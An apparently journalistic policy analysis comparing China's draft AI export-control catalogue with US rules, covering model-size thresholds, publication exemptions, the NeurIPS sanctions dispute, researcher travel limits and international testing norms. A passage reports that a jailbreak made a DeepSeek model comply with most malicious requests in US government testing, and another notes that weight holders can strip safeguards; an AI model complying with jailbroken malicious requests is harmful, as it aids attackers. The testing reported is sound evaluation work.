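China would prohibit exports of six of the 23 AI technologies on the proposed list and require licences for the other 17. The prohibited technologies include AI for writing malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, and AI agents built for defence or core government systems. Those needing a licence include large models, some less sensitive agents, chip designs and tools for finding software flaws.

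MOFCOM calls the revision routine. Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* lists earlier revisions in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025. They have not always been purely technical. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business, according to The Straits Times.

The entry for large models covers more than finished weights. It includes source code, the design of the model, methods for training it and running it faster, and key checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A company would need a licence to export any of these if the model met one of three tests:

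- it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten at the time of export

A model needs to meet only one of the tests. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, but that four had at least two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The parameter test currently matters most because many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which keeps their FLOP count low.

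Suppose a company trains a model with 2.4 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, but only 50 billion parameters are active for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, the training takes about

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is less than an eighth of the computing threshold. The company would need more than 330 trillion tokens, over eight times as much text, to reach 10^26 FLOP with the same design. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active for every token, the original training run would instead take

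6 × (2.4 × 10^12) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is almost six times the threshold. A rule based only on FLOP would therefore miss the first model and catch the second, although they are the same size. The parameter test catches both.

A developer could respond by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but if the model is good, it will probably still make the top ten in some ranking. The draft counts rankings of overall performance, specialised abilities, how often people use the model, safety and training efficiency. It does not name a ranking body, and different rankings often disagree, so a model could qualify by coming ninth on one specialised test.

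The top-ten test is also difficult to use in a contract. Because a model's rank on the date of export counts, one that ranks twelfth when the parties sign may need a licence when the developer delivers it. A model in the top ten at signing may no longer need one if competitors overtake it before delivery. MOFCOM calls its controls precise, which is fair for the two numerical tests but not for this one.

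The parameter test will cover more models as developers build larger ones. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technology from the catalogue, so it could raise the limit, but the draft sets no schedule.

### Models trained on sensitive data

A much smaller model could also need a licence because of its training data. The draft would restrict exports of large models that companies train on China's "important data" and then offer as a service. China's internet regulator defines such data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class.

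According to the Straits Times, the draft controls a model only if it meets the size or ranking test and was also trained on important data, so a large model trained only on ordinary data would not be controlled. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, who analyse the draft entry by entry, treat important data as a separate ground for control, as do Akin and National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The law firms are more likely to be right, since they work from the individual entries. On their reading, a two-trillion-parameter model would need a licence whatever its training data, and a small model trained on important data may need one as well.

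Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions to the important-data entry. One applies if the public can lawfully obtain the data. The other applies if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and do not substantially improve the model's ability to develop core technology in the relevant field. For this second exception, the company must also take the necessary security measures, and the model must not reproduce the data in its answers.

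The 0.1% limit allows larger models to include more important data. If regulators count tokens, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens could include 40 billion tokens of important data. The hospital agent from the earlier example, with 100 billion training tokens, could include 100 million. A specialised model is more likely to exceed the limit because its developer has less ordinary text to dilute the important data.

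The other tests still apply despite these exceptions. A company that keeps its important data below 0.1% still needs a licence if its model has two trillion parameters.

The rule can apply even when the data stay in China. For instance, a company might train a model on restricted geological surveys and send a customer only the weights. China's data-transfer rules apply only if the surveys cross the border, but the draft catalogue would cover the weights themselves. This precaution is sensible to some extent, because models can memorise parts of their training data. It will be hard to enforce, since an official cannot easily tell from the weights which documents the model was trained on.

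### Licences that MOFCOM would grant automatically

In the answers that IT之家 reproduces, MOFCOM promises automatic licences for several kinds of restricted export, including open-sourcing AI technology, building and running computing centres abroad, and joint research that uses foreign resources. Companies could export almost as soon as they filed the paperwork. MOFCOM also promises extra help for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, similar to the easier terms that the American entry gave to allies.

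The practical details are missing, and the analyst Alex Colville, quoted in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), doubts that anyone yet knows what immediate clearance will mean. If officials can delay or refuse an automatic licence, it differs little from an ordinary one.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, but the exemption does not cover a model's first release. According to National Law Review, a company publishing a new restricted model would have to use the automatic licence. Once published, the weights would be in the public domain and no longer controlled. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the catalogue becomes final.

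As currently worded, these rules may together make it easier to publish a model than to share it privately with one customer. Suppose a Chinese developer wants Amazon to run its new three-trillion-parameter model in Virginia. Sending Amazon a private copy of the weights would need an ordinary licence, because Amazon's data centre is not the developer's own cloud. If the developer published the weights instead, it could expect an automatic licence, and Amazon could then download them like anyone else. MOFCOM could close this gap in the final version, for example by giving automatic licences to trusted foreign hosts.

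If a model is in the restricted class, providing it through an API, an app or a website would not count as a technology export. Nor would providing a "lightweight" version that runs on a phone or another device, although the draft does not define how small that version must be. The exemption covers the model's answers, but not everything supplied with them. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that sending controlled technical documents to a customer along with an API service could still require a licence.

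MOFCOM's exemption does not mention models in the prohibited class, so it is unclear whether a chatbot trained on core data could lawfully answer a question from abroad. Controlling only the weights would make little sense if a model might repeat state secrets in its answers, so the final catalogue ought to address use from abroad.

The registration duty already in force applies when a company transfers ownership of listed technology abroad, licenses technology in China for foreign use, or lets a foreign person become its owner or actual controller. MOFCOM can add other cases. The company must report who is receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

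Whether an open-weight release needs registration today is debatable, because nothing is sold but the developer does license the model to users abroad. ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open-source releases. It also reports that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with interim registration. MOFCOM says it wants to learn what companies are exporting, and the completed forms should help it decide which exports to license.

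### Manus and the problem of companies that move

Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, so on paper an American company was buying a Singaporean one. On 8 January 2026, MOFCOM said it would examine whether the purchase complied with China's laws on export controls, technology trade and foreign investment, according to the industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026). A security review led by the state planning body later forced the parties to reverse the deal.

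The case is hard because it is unclear whether or when an export happened. The founders may have exported the technology when they took their code to Singapore, but they needed a licence for that only if the technology was already on China's list of controlled technologies. If the code was in Singapore before Meta became involved, the sale did not move it out of China. Beijing eventually used a security review, so it did not have to decide whether or when an export had taken place.

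ChinaTalk argues that the October draft effectively writes the Manus decision into export law, so a similar sale would need a licence even if the company moved its headquarters. This is right for a company that changes its registered address but leaves its engineers and code in Beijing, because the new owner would gain control of technology in China, which the registration duty covers. The draft would also restrict several kinds of agent technology, so it could cover a company like Manus even if the company hadn't trained a large model of its own.

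Whether the export rules apply is less clear when a company has already moved all its technology out of China. The registration duty refers to technology inside China, and MOFCOM says the basic question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A start-up that transferred all its code to Singapore years before a sale to Meta could argue that the sale moves nothing out of China. MOFCOM might argue that a relocation and a later sale are one transaction, especially if they were only a few months apart. If that argument failed, it would have to rely on investment review again.

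Controlled American technology stays under the EAR after it leaves the country, so a company that moved its code from Boston to Singapore might need permission to pass it on to a buyer in a third country. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can also review a foreign purchase of the company. China's technology catalogue does not clearly apply to technology that has already left the country, so the moment of departure matters much more there.

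A founder in China would therefore be wise to settle the question before moving. Once the catalogue is final, taking restricted technology to Singapore should require a licence, even if there is no buyer yet. Some founders may respond by starting their companies abroad, so that the technology is never in China.

### The same acts under both systems

The table compares American law in December 2026 with the Chinese draft. The American column covers only cases where no special restriction applies to the destination, the recipient or the use.

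| Act | United States | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sending weights to a foreign customer | An export, but usually no licence since BIS deleted 4E091 | Licence for a restricted model; ban if the company trained it on core data |
| Publishing weights | Generally outside the EAR once public | Automatic licence for the first release of a restricted model; no control afterwards |
| Running a model on a foreign server | An export if the weights go abroad, but usually no licence | Licence, possibly automatic on the developer's own cloud |
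| Answering a foreigner's prompt | No general licence requirement; BIS imposed one on two models in June 2026 | Not an export if the model is in the restricted class |
| Selling the company to a foreigner | Investment review, and export rules for any controlled technology the buyer receives | Registration already required for listed technology in China; licence likely once the catalogue is final |

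In June the United States cut off API access, which had not traditionally counted as an export, while China proposes to control model weights and leave most API access alone. For example, a bank in Jakarta might use an American model and a Chinese one, both over the internet. A letter from BIS could end its access to the American model overnight. Under China's proposal, the bank could keep using the Chinese model without an export licence, but it might have to wait for one if it wanted a private copy of the weights.

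Business models explain part of this. Most customers of American companies never receive model weights, so restricting weights would change little for them. Beijing, however, cannot control where Chinese technology goes unless it controls the weights. ChinaTalk describes the proposed limits on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. On that view, API access is fairly harmless apart from distillation, because the customer never sees how the model works.

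The large-model entry fits less well with MOFCOM's other justification. MOFCOM warns that criminals and other non-state groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, much as American officials warned about Fable. A criminal who wants help breaking into a power company needs the model's answers and may not need its weights. If a Chinese model had Fable's abilities, the entry would still let foreigners query it. The separate restriction on tools for finding software flaws might apply, but the draft does not specify whether offering such a tool through an API counts as exporting it.

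China has a reasonable case for controlling weights more strictly than API access, because nobody can take weights back once they are shared. A company that provides API access can watch for suspicious requests, close an account and improve its safeguards, whereas someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and work in private. But MOFCOM would grant automatic licences for publishing weights, the least reversible act in the table. If preventing misuse were the main aim, publication would need the most careful review.

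The American position has a different weakness, in that a developer cannot look up whether its next model will need a licence, because BIS now has no list entry for model weights and no published rule on when API access is an export. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases. In the meantime, a company with a powerful new model can offer it to the government for voluntary review but may still receive a letter after the launch.

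## Publishing research and the movement of researchers

American export controls mostly do not cover published research, and China proposes to exempt already public technology from its controls. Both governments have more influence over researchers, through grants, visas and travel restrictions.

### Why American export rules stop at publication

The American policy dates from the Cold War. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of whether the country needed controls on scientific information. The study found that the Soviet Union had obtained a lot of American technology, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

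President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), turned that finding into policy. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires secrecy, the funding agency has to classify the work, and it should consider this before awarding the grant. Agencies may not impose other restrictions unless a statute provides for them.

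In November 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, national security adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed to a group that had asked about NSDD-189 that the directive would remain in effect during a review of export controls (Rice, 2001, *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*).

NSDD-189 does not cover research that a company pays for itself. Companies and universities can use two exclusions in the EAR. The first, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, removes unclassified technology and software from the regulations once anyone can get it and pass it on freely, for example from a public website. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. An American researcher can therefore email such a draft to a co-author in Beijing without a licence.

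The second exclusion covers unpublished results of fundamental research, provided the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. It appears in section 734.8, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. A company that sponsors university research can ask for a short delay to protect a patent, or check that the paper does not reveal the company's own secrets, without ending the exclusion. If the university lets the sponsor veto the paper, the results lose the exclusion until the restriction ends. Showing them to a Chinese doctoral student in the laboratory could then count as a deemed export.

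Neither exclusion covers everything that researchers use. Confidential designs that a chip company gives a university for a project can remain controlled even though the project's results are not. The same distinction applies to work with organisations on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive American items. BIS advises that a collaboration limited to fundamental research needs no licence, but sending the partner a controlled item might. For example, an American professor can write a paper with a scientist at a listed Chinese university but needs a licence to send that scientist an H100.

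### How the exclusions apply to open weights

Posting a model's weights where anyone can download and share them appears to meet the definition of publishing. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models on the same reasoning. The first posting should not need a licence, since older official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2001) treated technology that becomes public through the transaction itself as outside the EAR.

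Whether model weights count as published could still depend on the terms of release. A developer that makes each user promise not to pass the weights on probably has not published them. A licence that allows free sharing but forbids certain uses, such as making weapons, is a harder case because it restricts use more than access.

Under section 734.8 of the EAR, research results that otherwise fall within the regulations' scope become subject to them once a company decides to keep the results proprietary. Commerce had its best claim over Claude Fable 5's weights because Anthropic had never released them. If Anthropic had posted them online before the June 2026 directive, the published-material exclusion would probably have applied, even though anyone could then have removed the model's safeguards.

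This makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse, but it does keep officials from deciding which scientific papers Americans may publish.

BIS already keeps some published encryption software and certain computer files for making guns under the EAR, even when they are freely available online. It could try to do the same with the weights of very capable models, but a developer would almost certainly challenge such a rule under the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case. The developer would have a harder case with weights, because programmers can read source code to learn how a program works but would learn little from reading a trillion numbers.

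### The first release of Chinese research

MOFCOM's proposed exemption for public technology covers academic papers and open-source releases, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The first release of a restricted model would still need an automatic licence.

Until the catalogue is final, companies have to decide for themselves whether a release needs registration. The form's question about exports without a contract suggests that some releases do, but ChinaTalk points out that the question could also refer to a company sharing code with its own foreign offices. On 20 November, Akin said that which activities need registration was still unsettled.

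On 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The registration requirement was only six days old, so the process was evidently quick for them. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account as saying that AI companies can continue their commercial work "as usual". But the broadcaster had an obvious reason to reassure the industry, and its report does not make clear whether the open-source releases or the licensing deals led the companies to register, so a smaller company still cannot tell whether posting weights online requires registration.

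Academic papers raise a similar problem. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company finds a faster way to train a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and submits a paper about it to a conference abroad. The draft catalogue would restrict training methods for models of that size. Foreign reviewers would receive the method before it was public, so the exemption for published papers would not clearly apply.

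An American author could rely on section 734.7, which explicitly protects conference submissions. The Chinese engineer might get one of the automatic licences that MOFCOM promises for open-sourcing and joint research, but it is unclear whether either category includes an ordinary paper. MOFCOM could resolve this by exempting manuscripts submitted for publication. For now, submitting the paper probably does not require registration, because the engineer neither sells the method nor licenses anyone abroad to use it.

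### Companies that choose to publish less

Companies also withhold research when no law requires them to. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, relying on unnamed current and former employees, that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months.

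Chinese companies have become more cautious too. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Alibaba had introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models. In August, Z.AI warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3.

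The October 2026 draft catalogue would ban exports of AI tools built to attack critical infrastructure, which may have influenced the November releases. But the draft does not fully explain Alibaba's decision, because Alibaba could expect an automatic licence to publish a large model under the proposal, and it could have tried to release the weights before the catalogue became final.

Alibaba may have wanted to keep customers paying for access, or to avoid blame if criminals misused the model. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba may also have received private guidance from officials, but there is no public evidence of this. The effect on outside researchers is the same in each case, but who is responsible depends on the reason. Alibaba's decision alone does not show that Beijing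 has restricted publication.

### The NeurIPS dispute

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most important meetings in AI research. Many scientists depend on it for recognition and jobs. A foundation in San Diego runs it, so American sanctions law applies even when the conference takes place abroad.

In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the institution with the most papers, according to figures from the research tracker AI World that The Wire China cites.

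On 23 March 2026 the foundation published a handbook for that year's conference. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that this was the first time NeurIPS had explicitly tied paper submissions to compliance with US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database that included Huawei, SenseTime and dozens of other Chinese organisations. If the foundation had applied the rule as written, it would have rejected papers from those organisations and their co-authors.

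The database combined lists with very different legal effects. The Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list is the strictest, and Americans generally cannot do business with the people and companies on it or provide services to them. Huawei and SenseTime were on a separate Treasury list of companies that the US government links to China's military. That list stops Americans from investing in their shares but does not stop anyone from reviewing their research. Both companies were also on BIS's Entity List.

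| List | Main restriction | Effect on a NeurIPS paper |
|---|---|---|
| SDN list (Treasury) | Freezes assets and bans most dealings, including services | NeurIPS will not review or publish it |
| Chinese military-industrial companies list (Treasury) | Bans Americans from trading in the companies' shares | None under the corrected policy |
| Entity List (BIS) | Requires a licence to supply items covered by the EAR | None for research the author intends to publish |

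Chinese scientific bodies reacted within days. The China Computer Federation, a professional association, called for a boycott, and some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help run the review process. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend. It would instead pay for trips to domestic conferences or to foreign ones that respected Chinese academics' rights, the journalist Eduardo Baptista reported.

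NeurIPS reversed the policy the same day. Its apology, reproduced in NeurIPS's *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), blames a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers. Under the corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the conference refuses papers only from people and institutions on the SDN list and those it reasonably believes represent or are affiliated with them. (The page places the office that keeps the list in the State Department. It is part of the Treasury.)

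The explanation is believable, because the original rule went much further than the law required and the organisers had little to gain by excluding some of their largest contributors. The corrected policy may still be stricter than necessary. It treats peer review as a prohibited service, but in 2004 the Treasury told the engineering association IEEE that it could review and copy-edit papers from Iran without a licence. But sanctions programmes differ, and a foundation without a large legal department has good reason to be careful.

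NeurIPS, a private organisation, excluded Huawei without an order from the US government. It went further than it had to because it misread a complicated set of lists and faced serious penalties for getting them wrong. Chinese researchers could lose access to another conference in the same way.

Despite the apology, CAST still refuses to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when it assesses scientists. This may do more lasting damage than the loss of travel money, because researchers who need a promotion may send their papers elsewhere even if the conference would welcome them. A Chinese scientist who had previously helped run the review process told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit, for fear that it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. The scientist spoke anonymously, and it is hard to estimate from this account how many researchers would not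 submit.

NeurIPS 2026 opens on 6 December in Sydney, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris, so there are no attendance figures yet. The conference website still lists a Peking University researcher among its tutorial chairs, so the boycott was not complete. The most useful measure of its effect will be the change in Chinese institutions' share of accepted papers between 2025 and 2026. Attendance is a poorer measure, since researchers may stay away because of cost or visa problems.

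CAST had good reason to object to the original rule, but China also uses lists to restrict cooperation. On 5 August 2026 MOFCOM added seven American organisations, including technology companies and a non-governmental organisation, to its Countermeasures List. People and institutions in China may not cooperate with them, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). Read literally, that ban could stop a Chinese academic from writing a paper with someone at one of those organisations.

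### Chinese limits on travel

Manus had moved to Singapore, but in March 2026 Chinese authorities summoned its chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, and barred them from leaving China, according to OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다*. According to the same article, Chinese leaders likened selling the company to Meta to selling off young seedlings.

Since then the government has adopted a more explicit legal basis for such bans. The State Council published Decree 841 on 22 July, and it took effect on 15 September. It lets MOFCOM and other authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break the rules on export controls or technology trade and the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Since July 2026, the State Council's regulations on outbound investment have also affected companies that send technical staff abroad.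 Reading the decree and these regulations together, the law firm CMS expects Chinese companies to be more cautious about technology deals and foreign partners to wait longer for them to close.

The decree could make the final catalogue much more intimidating, because an engineer who gives a foreign colleague the weights of a restricted model without a licence might lose the right to travel, whatever penalty the employer faces. The phrase "may endanger" also gives officials a lot of discretion. But the power to restrict travel depends on a violation, so it does not require every AI researcher to ask permission before a trip.

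In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Later reports said some AI staff at private companies needed official approval to travel abroad. These reports rely on anonymous sources, so it is unclear how many people the restrictions affect or whether officials apply them consistently.

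The reports are plausible. China has long controlled the passports of many officials and managers at state-owned companies, and it could extend that practice to private companies without publishing a rule. A researcher who fears losing a passport may also decline foreign invitations without being ordered to. But the evidence for a general approval system is much weaker than the evidence for Decree 841.

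### American limits on foreign researchers

American export law does not restrict most university collaboration, so federal agencies have relied on grant conditions. Since 2021, presidential policy has required researchers with federal funding to disclose foreign positions and financial support. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also bars people in certain foreign talent-recruitment programmes from federal research awards.

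In August 2026 the Defense Department asked 30 universities to audit their work with institutions on its "1286 list", according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce development centre. The list names foreign institutions that the department considers a risk to American research. An audit does not ban joint papers, but it may discourage universities that depend on defence money from collaborating with these institutions.

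Visa rules affect researchers earlier in their careers. Since June 2020 the United States has refused visas to many graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it believes help the Chinese military acquire civilian technology. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would "aggressively" revoke Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. Three months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, so students deciding where to do a five-year doctorate can't rely much on either statement.

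The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage, also discouraged collaboration. It began in November 2018 and ended in February 2022, after several cases against academics collapsed. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people still worry about whether to give a talk at a Chinese university. An unnamed professor at an American public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Those students may be avoiding American visa problems, or they may have better opportunities at home than they did ten years ago.

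Rules based on nationality create a different problem by dividing people who already work together. The think tank MacroPolo analyzed papers from NeurIPS 2022 and found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures do not measure citizenship. Many of the researchers educated in China have since become US citizens or permanent residents, whom American export rules do not treat as foreign persons.

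Even so, a company would find it hard to separate its staff. Suppose that 40% of a laboratory's researchers are foreign persons, and that it assigns people to ten-person teams without regard to nationality. The chance that a team has no foreign member is about

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%. A rule like the June 2026 directive would therefore affect almost every team. The laboratory could apply for licences, reorganise its projects or keep foreign staff away from the weights. Each option would slow the work, and the last would prevent some researchers from running experiments on the model they were helping to build.

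Such rules respond to a real security concern, since an employee with access to the weights could steal them or come under pressure from a foreign government. But nationality is a crude way to judge that risk, because citizens also steal secrets. Limiting who can copy the weights would help protect against theft by employees of any nationality.

### How the restrictions have affected research

Chinese-American collaboration in AI peaked in 2019, and the share of joint papers has fallen in recent years, according to research by Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney reported in The Wire China. Zhang analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in the Web of Science, a database of academic work.

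The timing fits both the China Initiative and the pandemic, which kept researchers from travelling for much of the next three years. The share of joint papers can also fall without any drop in their number. If 10,000 of 100,000 papers are joint, the share is 10%. If the total grows to 160,000 because Chinese universities publish more, the same 10,000 make up only 6.25%. China's output has grown quickly. Authors based there led 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, twice the 2020 level.

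Studies with a comparison group offer better evidence of cause. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative with other Chinese researchers. After 2018 the first group worked less with Americans, and the average quality of their papers and co-authors fell. The effect was stronger for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. This suggests the policy reduced China's access to useful expertise, as its supporters might have hoped.

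American scientists' research suffered too. *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied the National Institutes of Health's investigations into foreign ties, which also began in 2018. It used the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The first group became less productive, especially when the comparison accounted for the influence of their papers. The pandemic is a less likely explanation here than for Zhang's result because both groups lived through it, though China's borders stayed closed for longer than most.

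That study covers the life sciences, so its findings may not apply to AI. A biologist may depend on a partner's samples or patients, whereas an AI researcher can often download the partner's code. But much of the knowledge needed to train a large model never appears in a paper, and researchers pass it on by working together.

Many scientists seem to have been afraid even though nobody had investigated them. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Scientists with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, and many who had thought about leaving may stay because moving a family and a laboratory is hard.

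Most leading Chinese AI researchers already working in the United States appear to have stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traced 100 who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. The figure does not include students who decided never to come, and a fall in student arrivals could take years to affect the number of senior researchers.

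## Whether Chinese practice challenges international norms on monitoring

Most governments have endorsed testing AI models and reporting serious incidents, but only in non-binding documents. They have never agreed to track each other's chips or training runs, and they openly disagree about export controls, so there is no international norm in these areas for China to challenge. China falls short of the expectations on testing and reporting, as does the United States, which since 2025 has also opposed UN bodies that might develop them.

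### Outside testing of frontier models

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. It mentions testing as part of that responsibility but does not specify who should do it. The next day, the EU and ten countries, including the United States but not China, backed a separate statement that gave governments a role in testing models before and after release.

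In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.AI, promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. They also agreed to consider evaluations by independent testers and their home governments, "as appropriate". Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but China again did not sign.

The broadest endorsement came in March 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution that the United States had drafted and China had co-sponsored. The resolution encourages countries to have AI systems tested before deployment and to let outsiders report flaws and incidents. It is not legally binding, but China's co-sponsorship makes it hard for its government to claim that testing is a foreign idea.

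Only some governments test AI models together. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. Its members have run joint tests, and around the time of the launch the American and British institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. China was not a founding member, though in February 2025 it set up a counterpart to these institutes, an association of universities and laboratories. The other founders were all partners of the United States, so China's absence may reflect who was invited more than Beijing's view of testing.

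The EU has gone furthest. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, wherever the developers are based. The requirement binds companies selling in the EU's 27 countries, but other governments have not accepted it as a rule for themselves.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, though The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits. Neither China nor the United States signed, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Six governments is far fewer than the 28 at Bletchley. More may join later, but so far fewer governments have signed as the promises have become more specific.

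Chinese models are in one respect easier for outsiders to test than most American ones, because anyone can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's testing centre tested several DeepSeek models this way. With a common jailbreak, one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued in Paris that year that open models give people a better chance of finding and fixing problems. Open models do make problems easier to find, but fixing them is harder because testers get the weights when everyone else does.

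### Reporting serious incidents

Governments increasingly expect AI developers to report serious incidents to them. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require this for the most powerful models, as will New York's RAISE Act from January. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, which would include many incidents caused by AI.

The expectation that governments notify each other is much weaker for AI than for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states negotiated a convention that requires a government to notify others of an accident if its radioactive release could cross a border and affect their safety. China and the United States are both parties. The convention defines what triggers a notification and who must receive it, while no AI agreement defines either.

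Chinese law also makes some sharing harder. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own software products to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a very dangerous flaw in Log4j, free software used on servers worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw. The engineer had told the people who could fix the flaw, so the penalty probably taught other companies to tell the government first.

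AI models are now good at finding such flaws, which makes the rule more important than it was in 2021. If a Chinese model found a weakness in software used by foreign hospitals, the rule would allow its developer to warn the software's maker but not the hospitals. US intelligence agencies also keep some of the flaws they find secret so that they can use them.

### Tracking chips and large training runs

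There is little sign of an international norm on monitoring. The EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The largest Chinese models use about twice that, so their developers would have to notify the Commission before selling them in Europe. The United States required reports on the largest training runs for little more than a year and then dropped the requirement. China has no public register of training runs, and the Chinese and US governments do not exchange such information.

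Researchers have come closer to agreement than governments have. At a meeting near Oxford in October 2023, scientists including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal called for compulsory registration of models above a certain capability level. A norm can exist among researchers before states adopt it, but a statement by a couple of dozen eminent scientists is only a start.

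Tracking chips is mainly an American policy. BIS wants to know where advanced chips are because it restricts who may have them. Other countries cooperate, to varying degrees, to satisfy American licensing rules, but none has the right to ask where American companies keep their own chips.

### Coordinated export control

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the main international group for controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology. Its 42 members, including the United States and Russia, agree by consensus on a list of items to control, but each decides for itself which exports to license. China is not a member, so the group's rules do not apply to it, although its own dual-use list covers many of the same goods.

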